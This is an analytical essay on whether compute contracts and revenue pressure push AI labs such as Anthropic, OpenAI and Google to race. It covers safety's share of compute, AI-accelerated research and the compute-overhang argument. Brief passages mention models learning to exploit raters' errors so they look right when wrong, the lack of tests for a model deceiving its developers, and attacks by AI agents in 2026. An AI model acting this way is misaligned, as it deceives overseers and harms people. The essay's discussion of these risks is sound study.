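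One of Anthropic's financing deals directly penalises slow growth. UA.News, summarising a report in Fortune, describes a March 2026 agreement that lets Anthropic pay Broadcom for leased equipment with up to $42 billion of convertible notes. The interest rate is normally 9%, but if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, it rises to 13% and Broadcom can convert the notes into shares at a 15% discount to the market price. On the full $42 billion, the higher rate would cost an extra $1.7 billion a year. Anthropic could pay that, but the extra interest would fall due when slow growth had already made money tighter.

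### Whether revenue needs new models

More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter came from models less than six months old. That figure includes revenue from existing customers who switched when Anthropic released a better Claude, many of whom would otherwise have kept using the old one. It therefore doesn't show that Anthropic would lose most of its income if it stopped releasing models for six months.

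Falling prices are better evidence of commercial pressure. Hürriyet Daily News cites an estimate by the research firm Morningstar that the price of processing a given amount of text at a given level of performance fell by 97% between the end of 2024 and autumn 2026, from $17 to $0.50. A company that offered the same model throughout and matched the market price would have had to sell 34 times as much to earn the same revenue. Open models, which anyone can download and modify, are on average only about four months behind closed ones. Anthropic can charge a premium while its models are ahead, but it soon loses that premium if it stops improving them.

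Anthropic's growth slowed from 145% in the second quarter of 2026 to 45% in the third. thezvi, a newsletter about AI, attributes this partly to customers' dislike of several Claude models and partly to OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Mint reports that within weeks Astra accounted for about 13% of business spending on AI as measured by Ramp, an expenses platform, compared with 8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable. Anthropic's revenue still grew quickly. By September, the customers it already had a year earlier were spending about nine times as much, so the immediate danger was slower growth rather than a mass loss of customers.

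Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that new models drive customers' usage and therefore revenue, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, a Swedish article drawing on Reuters. The article reports that the prospectus also described a steady stream of overlapping launches as a normal part of being at the frontier. According to thezvi, Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and the company warns that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it. If so, Anthropic has asked investors to fund the development that its researcher Hubinger worries about most.

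### Ten days in September

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down. Within a week, Reuters reported, citing three sources, that Anthropic was considering a new model to counter Astra before its share sale. Opus 5.5 came out ten days after the essay. Anthropic said the slowdown it wanted applied to future models that could fully automate AI research, not to current ones.

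That explanation is consistent with the essay, and Mint reports that the discussions about the release included the model's safety. The possible motives are still hard to separate. Anthropic had a rival with a popular model, a share sale to prepare and a large compute bill, and each was a reason to release Opus 5.5 quickly. Reuters' sources mentioned competition and the timing of the share sale, so commercial pressure was probably part of the decision, but this doesn't show that the compute contracts were decisive.

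Investors also pushed in different directions. Higher interest rates had made them more anxious about when AI companies would turn a profit, and Anthropic was debating how much to spend on new models while also improving its profitability. A frontier model costs a lot to train before it earns anything, so a shareholder who wants profit soon may prefer that the company train fewer. According to Inc. Russia, Anthropic's advisers and existing investors also insisted that slower releases would do its finances little harm because its current models already earned so much. They had shares to sell, and so a reason to be reassuring, but their claim is fairly plausible for a delay of a few months, given Anthropic's reserves.

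### What OpenAI gave up for money

OpenAI's history is better evidence that paying for compute changes a company, because OpenAI changed its legal structure to raise the money. In 2019 it created a company that could take investors' money, and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Anything beyond that would go to OpenAI's nonprofit, whose board kept control and owed its duty to the mission rather than to investors.

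The board tested that arrangement on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and supplied its compute, but had no seat on the board and no power to overrule it. Within three days, Nadella had offered Altman and Brockman jobs leading a new research group at Microsoft, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had threatened to follow them. If the board had held out and the employees had carried out their threat, OpenAI would have lost almost all its staff to its compute supplier. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

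Microsoft had no vote on the board but got the outcome it wanted because it could offer the staff both jobs and the chips to continue their work. The episode shows that a board can have full legal authority over a company and still be unable to use it against the people who supply the money and the compute. It is weaker evidence that financial interests overrode safety concerns, because the board had not accused Altman of neglecting safety, and many employees were loyal to him or stood to gain from a planned sale of their shares.

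In October 2025 OpenAI restructured again, removing the cap on investors' returns and turning its commercial arm into a public-benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Its contract with the Japanese investor SoftBank had tied funding to this decision by letting SoftBank invest billions of dollars less if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of that year. OpenAI had earlier planned to end the nonprofit's control as well, but dropped that plan after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Microsoft, which had backed OpenAI with $13.75 billion, held 27% of the company after the restructuring, according to NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions*.

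By December 2025, OpenAI's reported commitments had reached $1.4 trillion. Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* also gives OpenAI's forecast of a $74 billion operating loss in 2028, about three-quarters of that year's expected revenue. Anthropic expected to make a profit the same year. If having to pay for computing power makes a company hurry, OpenAI should be in more of a hurry than Anthropic.

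OpenAI's decisions that December don't quite fit this pattern. After Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT, pausing work on advertising and shopping tools that might have brought in money. He seems to have been more worried about losing users to Google than about that year's bills, although OpenAI needed revenue from those users to pay later bills.

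### Google's cushion

Google makes most of its money outside AI, mainly from advertising, whereas nearly all of Anthropic's revenue comes from AI. Google could still pay for its data centres if Gemini earned nothing for a year. If commercial pressure came mainly from compute bills, Google should have been the most patient of these companies.

Google was patient until ChatGPT appeared, then hurried to announce Bard in early 2023. It had no unpaid compute bill to worry about, and its search business gave it the money to wait, but a chatbot might take that business away. This is the best evidence against putting too much blame on compute contracts, because Google raced even though it didn't need AI revenue.

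Even Google's financial reserves have limits. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported in June that Google planned to raise $80 billion to expand its AI infrastructure. Google has also committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic, a competitor, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, and Anthropic is to spend well over $100 billion on Google's computing services. Google therefore profits from Anthropic's growth as both a shareholder and a supplier, as does Amazon. Both companies also resell Claude to their cloud customers.

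In November 2023, after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, Microsoft put pressure on the board by offering to hire him and OpenAI's staff. Anthropic is less likely to face similar pressure because it has several compute suppliers, and none of them provides most of its compute. Google and Amazon hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, but Microsoft was able to influence OpenAI without a vote. Still, three or four competing suppliers would find it harder to act together than Microsoft did to act alone.

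### How much room Anthropic has

Anthropic's defenders can point out that it already has more demand than it can meet. In the first half of 2026, it spent at most 27% of its compute bill on serving paying customers, while training, research and internal use took about two-thirds. If it trained fewer new models, it could use some of its chips to serve more customers with its current models and might earn more in the short run. On this view, the contracts oblige Anthropic to find a use for its chips, but training the next model is only one possible use. It could also give more of them to safety research, though that wouldn't bring in revenue to pay for them.

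This reply is good as long as customers still want the current models, but cheaper rivals would start to catch up after a few months. Slowing down also saves almost no money under a non-cancellable contract. A company that rents chips by the month saves money when it cancels a training run, but one that has already committed to paying for the chips must pay either way, so the extra cost of going ahead looks small.

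Anthropic could try to lease spare chips to another company. SpaceX already rents chips to Anthropic that its own AI arm might have used. But Google's specialised chips, which Broadcom produces, make up a large part of Anthropic's orders, and an analyst at the ratings agency KBRA warned that they are harder to lease again than Nvidia's because fewer customers can use them. Leasing chips to another frontier company might also do little to reduce existential risk, because it would mainly change who trained the next model and might not slow development.

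Anthropic, like OpenAI, is a public-benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing AI for the long-term benefit of humanity, which protects them legally if they delay a profitable model but doesn't oblige them to delay one. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue a company for failing to strike that balance, so other people affected by its decisions can't. Anthropic warns investors that it can't guarantee it will achieve its purpose, as Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) points out. The columnist complains that public shareholders will have no voice in how the company is run, but this may reduce commercial pressure by making it harder for them to demand faster releases.

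Public-benefit status offers much less protection against suppliers and lenders than against shareholders. It lets Anthropic's directors accept lower profits for the sake of humanity, but it doesn't let them reduce a lease payment to Broadcom. As Anthropic's commitments grow, more of the pressure on it comes from suppliers and lenders, who have no duty to serve its mission.

Amodei says this pressure can favour safety. He told Fortune that businesses want models they can control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). On this view, safety work helps bring in the revenue that pays for more of it. He also said he would rather have the largest revenue than the largest data centre, according to Fortune (2026). Customers have good reason to pay for a model that follows instructions and doesn't delete their files, but less reason to pay for research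 on controlling a superintelligence, because that research would mostly benefit other people. Anthropic told investors that its safety work takes a lot of resources and has an unclear return.

### Evidence that would separate bills from rivalry

The most convincing evidence would be a document in which someone cites a payment or revenue target as the reason for overruling a safety concern. Musk's lawsuit produced similar evidence about OpenAI's need for capital, but it concerned the company's structure, not the release of a dangerous model. Coxon had the opportunity to report something similar at Anthropic and did not.

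AI companies sometimes make decisions that cost them money, which is evidence that commercial pressure doesn't always prevail. Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express. *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test* (Grandhi, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company cut off customers who were violating its policies and who had brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue that year. That is about $2 billion over nine months. Anthropic's motive may have been partly self-interested, because these customers probably included rival developers training their own models on Claude's answers. OpenAI's decision in September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds is stronger evidence, because the company had planned to release the model in October and its finances were weaker than Anthropic's.

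The SpaceX contract will provide a test in 2027, when Anthropic can cancel it. If Anthropic then gives up the capacity and slows its training, that would suggest the fixed payments had kept it from slowing earlier. If it keeps all the chips and continues at full speed, it would be choosing to pay $3.1 billion a month to stay at the frontier, and contracts it couldn't escape would be a weaker explanation for its pace, at least for that part of its compute.

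Comparing companies would give better evidence. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each found the same worrying behaviour in a finished model, and OpenAI and Anthropic, which depend on AI revenue, released theirs while Google waited, that would be good evidence that computing bills had changed the decision. If all three released their models, rivalry alone could explain it, and paying off all of Anthropic's contracts would not slow the race much.

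## How much computing power goes to safety, and when safety work speeds up AI

Anthropic's founders argued that safety researchers needed frontier models to experiment on, which was part of their reason for buying so much compute. In September 2026 the company reported how much of that compute its safety work uses. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that outsiders track how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its compute.

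In one sample week, 13 to 20 July 2026, about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) gives alignment, interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and evaluations as examples of safety work. For research carried out by AI agents, the share was 12%. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Anthropic classified work as capability research if it helped safety and capability equally, so both figures tend to understate safety's share.

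The 6% is a share of research compute only. Training, research and internal use take about two-thirds of Anthropic's compute bill, so safety research gets roughly 4% of the total. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Epoch AI's Josh You, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If the July week was typical, safety research used about $400 million of that, nearly as much as Anthropic's entire 2023 compute bill of $433 million.

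Anthropic's supporters and critics can both use these numbers. The company now spends almost as much on compute for safety research in a quarter as it spent on all compute in 2023, and it could not have done so without selling Claude. It also spends about 16 times as much on compute for the rest of its research. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that one critic, Nathan Calvin, listed the company's massive internal spending on faster AI research among his reasons for doubting it. Amodei responded by listing sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, including delaying its Mythos model.

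One week is a small sample, and a big training run that week would have lowered the percentage. Anthropic also points out that safety research usually needs less compute than large training runs, so the share of its researchers who work on safety could be well above 6%. That may be why safety's share of compute is higher for agents, if people still direct most of the largest runs.

### OpenAI's 20%

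In July 2023, OpenAI formed a Superalignment team under Sutskever and Jan Leike and gave it four years to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. The company pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by that date, to be used over the four years.

In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute and that OpenAI had prioritized products over safety. Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen anonymous sources, that the team never came close to receiving 20% and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Leike's public account is consistent with theirs. This is the clearest case of a company raising money for compute in the name of safety and then using the compute for something else.

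Keeping the promise might not have achieved much by now either, because it covered only the compute OpenAI had in 2023. By You's estimate, OpenAI's compute spending grows about threefold a year. If its compute grew at the same rate, a fifth of its 2023 compute would have been about 7% of the total after one year and less than 1% after three.

Google DeepMind doesn't seem to have published a comparable figure. The forum post *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* counts publications instead, using a language model to sort research titles from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind by topic. The post cautions against comparing DeepMind closely with the other two, because DeepMind's list is an index of papers and theirs are closer to a selection of featured work. The count also doesn't measure computing power, since a paper on interpretability counts the same as one on a giant training run.

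### Why a percentage doesn't settle what is enough

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2024 that at least a third of AI research budgets go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6% is far below that, but it is hard to say how dangerous that gap is.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, tackles this with much the same takeoff scenario as in his paper on races, but with a single company under a regulator. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers all later danger. Gan assumes that half of this learning needs no dedicated compute, since a company learns something just by studying the models it has deployed. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute, *s*, which is 5% when the company goes at full speed:

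speed of learning = ½ + ½ × √(*s* ÷ 5%)

Doubling the share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth, and raising it to 20% speeds up learning by half.

| Use of compute in Gan's scenario | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Steady extra safety, taken from customers | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
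| Steady extra safety, taken from capability research | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 54.8% |
| Early extra safety, taken from customers | 50% | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52.1% |

Customers lose the same amount of service in each of the last three rows. (The third assumes that they couldn't use the chips freed when capability research ends.) The company in the bottom row devotes a large share of its compute to safety until it is 30% of the way through the takeoff, then goes back to 5%. Anyone sampling a week of its compute after that would see the same split as at full speed, although its overall chance of catastrophe is 23 points lower. Safety knowledge gained early is worth more because it protects against everything that comes later.

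At the allocation in the second row, moving a unit of compute to safety from capability research removes 25% more danger than moving it from customers, because slower progress leaves more time to learn. But slower progress also delays the benefits of better AI. In Gan's model, taking compute from capability research gives up less benefit for the same reduction in danger only once capability research uses more than 64% of compute. At least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, so Gan concludes that extra safety compute should come out of capability research. However, the 73% includes free users, internal use and safety research, so capability research's share could be below 64%.

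The quality of safety research matters at least as much as the amount of compute it gets. In the model, if safety research taught the company nothing, moving compute to it from capability research would increase the danger, because the company would spend longer at each dangerous level without learning how to handle it.

Gan also compares a regulator who must choose a rule before knowing how safety research works with one who already knows. In the worst case, not knowing raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.9 percentage points. Learning whether safety research also advances capability would eliminate that increase, while learning whether it is unproductive wouldn't reduce it at all. These numbers come from an assumed scenario, and Gan does not offer them as forecasts. But to apply a rule like his, an auditor would have to know which safety work speeds up AI.

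### Safety research that made a better product

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is safety work that sped up AI. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer people will prefer, and developers train the language model to write answers that the second model scores highly. Christiano, Leike, Legg, Amodei and two colleagues introduced the modern version in 2017, while working at OpenAI and DeepMind. They wanted a way to teach an AI system a goal that nobody could write down exactly.

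In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tested the method on language models. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Customers and safety researchers both want a model that does what they ask, so the results were attractive commercially as well as for safety. For the largest model, the added training took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3.

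In his 2023 defence of this work, Christiano guessed that it had brought powerful AI forward by only a few days. He also argued that researchers needed a simple method that worked on existing models before they could study how it would fail on stronger ones, and he warned against treating all progress on human feedback as progress on alignment. Habryka objected that the method had sped up the race through ChatGPT. Stephen Casper and colleagues objected in 2023 that the people rating the answers make mistakes that a model can learn to exploit, so the training may teach it to look right when it is wrong. A company could then sell a model with fewer visible faults while knowing less about those that remain.

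The compute figure is also a problem for anyone who wants to limit capability research. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) suggest counting doubtful cases as capability work, partly because companies might relabel their projects to get round a limit. That seems sensible, but they also treat work that uses little compute as negligible, even though training with human feedback used very little compute and helped to produce ChatGPT.

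Higher scores on safety benchmarks can also reflect gains in general capability. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues, several of them at the Center for AI Safety, ran dozens of language models through standard tests of knowledge and reasoning and combined the results into one capability score per model. They then measured how closely each safety benchmark correlated with that score. The correlation was about 0.8 for both TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and ETHICS, which tests moral judgement. A company could improve on both just by training a bigger model, and then describe the improvement as progress on safety.

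On another benchmark, which tests knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models scored as more dangerous, with a correlation of around −0.9 between capability and safety. The result could also depend on the choice of measure. Two common ways of scoring whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy gave opposite impressions, because one of them also rewards correct answers.

A safety problem can be real even if progress on it correlates highly with general ability. If models stop repeating falsehoods as they grow, that is good news, but it is a poor reason to give safety researchers credit or extra chips. The study weakens the evidence for Jensen and colleagues' assumption that safety improves with compute, since their benchmarks partly tested helpfulness, which probably rises with general ability. Safety training doesn't always improve capability, however. In the later paper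 *Safety Tax* (2025), Tiansheng Huang and colleagues found that training reasoning models to refuse harmful requests made them worse at reasoning. The research most likely to speed up a race is therefore the kind that customers would pay for anyway.

### When AI does the safety research

Many researchers hope that AI systems will do much of the safety work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes an early attempt. The company gave a group of Claude agents an open question in AI safety, whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant that the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant that it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed all the experiments,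 but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result also didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

This work requires proposing ideas, testing them and deciding what to try next, and so does capability research. In another test, Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. A company that trains Claude to do safety research well has therefore also trained it to do capability research well, and decides afterwards how to divide its chips between the two.

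Claude's judgement was less impressive than its speed. Anthropic examined 129 moments when a researcher had followed a bad lead, and asked Claude Mythos Preview to suggest a next step. A separate Claude judged the suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better only about 20% of the time.

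By August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from 1% in March. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* explains that in these tasks Claude does most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

### How much faster Anthropic is going

It is hard to tell from figures on staff output how much faster the models themselves are improving. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent said Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much.

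Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubted the fourfold figure, because a gain that large would mean powerful AI was much closer than its author believed. Anthropic had estimated that doubling its overall progress would take a productivity gain of around 40-fold, about ten times what it was seeing. Redwood guessed that a fivefold speed-up of researchers' work would be enough. Thomas Kwa inferred from the code figures that researchers had plausibly more than doubled their productivity, though others at METR disagreed. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research. METR thought the staff survey behind that conclusion was of little use as evidence, partly because of its small sample and how its questions were framed.

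METR then spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, with access to internal data, unreleased models and staff. In November it concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, improvement was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. METR attributed about 80% of the change to the use of AI, but called that number very uncertain.

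The estimate may be too high, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. It may be too low if automation spreads to more of the research. By October, staff using the best internal model were claiming to be 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and wasn't confident. Even so, a doubling surprised many specialists. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

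Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted much of the key evidence. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. This is a reasonable worry, though the secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead. METR, which could compare the company's public and private statements, found that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

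If safety research had also doubled its pace, researchers would know as much at each level of capability as before, but governments and everyone else would still have half as long to prepare. There is reason to doubt that it has, because AI speeds up work most when a computer can check the result, as with faster code or higher benchmark scores. Nobody has a test that reliably shows whether a very capable model is deceiving its developers. The agents' 97% came on a problem with a clear score, and their solution worked less well outside that problem.

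### What Google DeepMind reported

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI research as a whole, and rated the risk from AI-accelerated research as low for now. The Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026) describes the evidence, which included a survey of 12 senior staff. AI wrote more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of changes still needed a person's input, and the new Gemini 4 Argon model solved only about half of an internal test of research tasks.

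DeepMind also tracks its models' progress with an index of 92 tests. The index rose by 0.091 points a month before April 2026 and 0.118 points a month afterwards. That is a speed-up of about 1.3 times, the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic, but DeepMind reasonably called the difference statistically insignificant. The data are therefore compatible with either no acceleration or a modest one. DeepMind attributed Argon's above-trend score to more investment and compute, though METR had ruled out more compute as the cause at Anthropic.

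Six weeks later DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had succeeded Hassabis in August, credited recursive self-improvement for the company's faster progress, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). Both accounts could be slanted, since a chief executive has a reason to make a comeback sound exciting and a company has a reason to play down risks in its own safety report, but the October report at least included numbers. Anthropic may be further along than Google, but no outsider has examined Google's data as METR examined Anthropic's.

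### Higher before the fall

Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne make a more general case against safety work in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024). They assume that AI systems will eventually fail, that more powerful systems do more damage when they fail, and that safety measures let systems become more powerful before they fail. If all three assumptions hold, safety work makes the disaster worse, just as equipment that delays a climber's inevitable fall makes the climber fall from higher up.

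The third assumption describes fairly well how frontier companies operate. Anthropic told investors that it has delayed releases so its safety measures could keep pace with its models' capabilities. Under a policy like that, better safety measures let a company release stronger models sooner.

The first assumption is much more doubtful. Suppose that without safety measures a system is certain to fail and do damage *d*, and that with them it has a chance *p* of failing and doing a larger damage *D*. The measures are worth having if

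*pD* < *d*

If failure is certain, *p* is 1 and the measures always do harm. The measures have to bring the chance of failure below one in ten if they allow systems that would do ten times the damage.

Cappelen and his co-authors argue that safety work would have to be almost perfect to prevent failure altogether, since small risks accumulate. A 2% chance of disaster each year becomes a 64% chance over 50 years. But this assumes that the yearly risk never falls. If safety research halved it every ten years, the total risk would level off at about 26%. Gan's model works this way, with knowledge reducing all later danger.

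Another reply is that safety measures can limit the damage, for example by keeping a failing system off the internet. The three philosophers answer that fallible people have to build and run any such safeguard, and that the balance between safeguards and dangers will fluctuate, so one bad swing could be disastrous. This is a good reason not to rely on a single safeguard, but it doesn't show that having none would be better. That is particularly true once systems are powerful enough to kill everyone, because extra power can't make that outcome worse.

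The argument also depends on early failures stopping or redirecting development while the damage is still small. The attacks by AI agents in the summer of 2026 partly tested this. Afterwards, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI arm supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump did not, and Anthropic soon released Opus 5.5 anyway.

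## Whether building early prevents a sudden jump later

Some people at OpenAI have argued that delay can make the eventual danger worse, as Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue of the safety measures they criticise. Chips become cheaper and more powerful every year, whether or not anyone is training frontier models. If researchers stopped for five years, a stock of unused chips would build up, known as a compute overhang, and the first company to start again could use far more compute than anybody had used before. Its models might then improve by several years' worth in a few months, leaving safety researchers and governments hardly any time to study each stage. They conclude that it would be safer to start early and use the chips as they arrive.

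If this is right, a company that speeds up AI early on will slow the later, more dangerous part of the race. Then *a*, the risk the company adds through speed, could be small or even negative.

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which OpenAI published in February 2023, Altman wrote that many people at the company thought the safest future was one in which AGI arrived soon and then improved slowly. He argued that an early arrival made slow improvement more likely "due to less of a compute overhang", and might also make it easier for developers to coordinate.

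LessWrong readers discussing the essay under *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* disagreed about what Altman meant. One pointed out that companies in 2023 could still greatly increase their use of compute, so an AGI invented then would have had plenty of room for a jump. Another thought he meant that after a ten-year delay AGI might run on a small cluster or even a laptop, which would let small projects build something dangerous. Under an older definition, in AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang*, there is an overhang if enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when somebody works out the software. The first such system could then soon become many.

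### Chips that exist because of AI

The argument's weakest assumption is that chips would accumulate at the same pace without the race. This was roughly true in OpenAI's early years, when enough chips already existed for Amodei to ask for 10,000 to train GPT-3. Nvidia originally designed this kind of chip for video games, and the chips would probably have kept improving for a while even if nobody had trained a large language model. OpenAI used up some spare computing capacity that another company might otherwise have discovered later, with better chips.

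After ChatGPT, AI companies no longer relied on chips that manufacturers would have made anyway. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the total stock of computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year.

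Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) credits OpenAI with starting the boom, but estimates that the company used only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The five frontier developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. Much of the rest probably serves smaller developers, image and video models, robotics and social media recommendation systems, and some of that demand would exist without a race. But OpenAI's share was rising, because its computing power was growing about fourfold a year while the world's roughly tripled.

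In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, Friar describes OpenAI's compute strategy as a loop. More capable models allow better products, the products bring in more demand, and what OpenAI learns from that demand helps it improve the whole system, including its chips and data centres. Each success gives a company that works this way a reason to build more, so it isn't using up a fixed stock of chips.

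In February 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was talking to the United Arab Emirates and other investors about raising up to $7 trillion to make AI chips. Lovely objected in *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* that the plan would enlarge the overhang Altman had warned about a year earlier. Lovely predicted that Altman would not raise $7 trillion, but noted that even 1% of it would nearly double annual spending on chipmaking equipment.

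Altman could have answered part of the objection by saying that chips in constant use are not an overhang. But if the first AGI needs almost all the compute that anyone can get, it will improve slowly, because more will be hard to find. Plentiful chips remove that limit even if none of them sits idle. *Sam Altman’s $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics* (Daniel, 2024) quotes a less substantial reply from Altman, that people could "grind to help secure our collective future" or write Substacks about why it would fail. OpenAI has since designed its own chip, Jalapeño, which it unveiled in June 2026, according to Semafor's *OpenAI pulls ahead on custom chips* (2026). The chip runs finished models for users, which can free other chips for research.

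The overhang argument is much weaker for companies that joined later. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that demand continues to exceed supply, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) finds that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. If Anthropic or xAI had never existed, other companies would have taken their chips or manufacturers would have made fewer, so there would be no large surplus of unused chips.

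How much computing capacity would accumulate during a pause depends mainly on how much computing hardware people keep buying. If the world's capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would be about 120 times as large after a five-year pause. If spending instead stayed flat and each dollar bought 30% more computing power every year, roughly the historical rate, capacity would grow only about eightfold. (Both figures ignore chips that wear out.) An eightfold increase could still produce a jump, but a much smaller one.

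Chip supply would also take time to respond to a pause. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years, so factories would keep finishing projects they began before the pause. Non-cancellable contracts like Anthropic's would also help keep chips coming. A company that orders years ahead because it fears falling behind therefore increases the overhang from any later pause.

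### The search for overhangs elsewhere

*Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (AI Impacts, 2023) looks for the same pattern outside AI. It counts a case as an overhang if growth stopped for an outside reason, such as a war or a ban, and then resumed unusually fast because the technology's main input had kept improving in the meantime. It covers a database of 135 entries and another 21 case studies, several hundred graphs in all, and found only one case that came close to meeting this definition.

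Progress on the land speed record stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War, but engineers kept improving engines and developed the jet. Private buyers could not easily get jet engines until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time, and the record then rose very quickly for two years. It didn't quite return to the pre-war trend, and progress soon stalled again.

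Optical cables looked more promising on a graph, which showed a pause and then a rapid catch-up, but nobody had stopped work on them. Engineers had needed three separate improvements to work at once, which took longer and then produced a bigger gain. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* also considers Prohibition in the United States but finds no cost data good enough to test the idea, though Americans drank less after it ended than before it began. The author added in the LessWrong discussion that something similar might have happened to the US navy between the world wars, but not to the navies of the other great powers.

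AI Impacts concluded that an overhang is plausible for AI but shouldn't be the default expectation, and that progress after a pause would more likely resume at a similar or slower pace. Governments rarely lift a ban completely. In 1975, for example, scientists replaced a temporary ban on recombinant DNA experiments with strict guidelines. Investors and students also move to other fields when they think a ban might last. A pause should also slow improvement in the chips AI depends on, because AI is one of their main markets. This makes the closest precedent, land speed records, a poor match for AI. Jet engines could keep improving while nobody was setting records because very fast cars account for practically none of the market for them.

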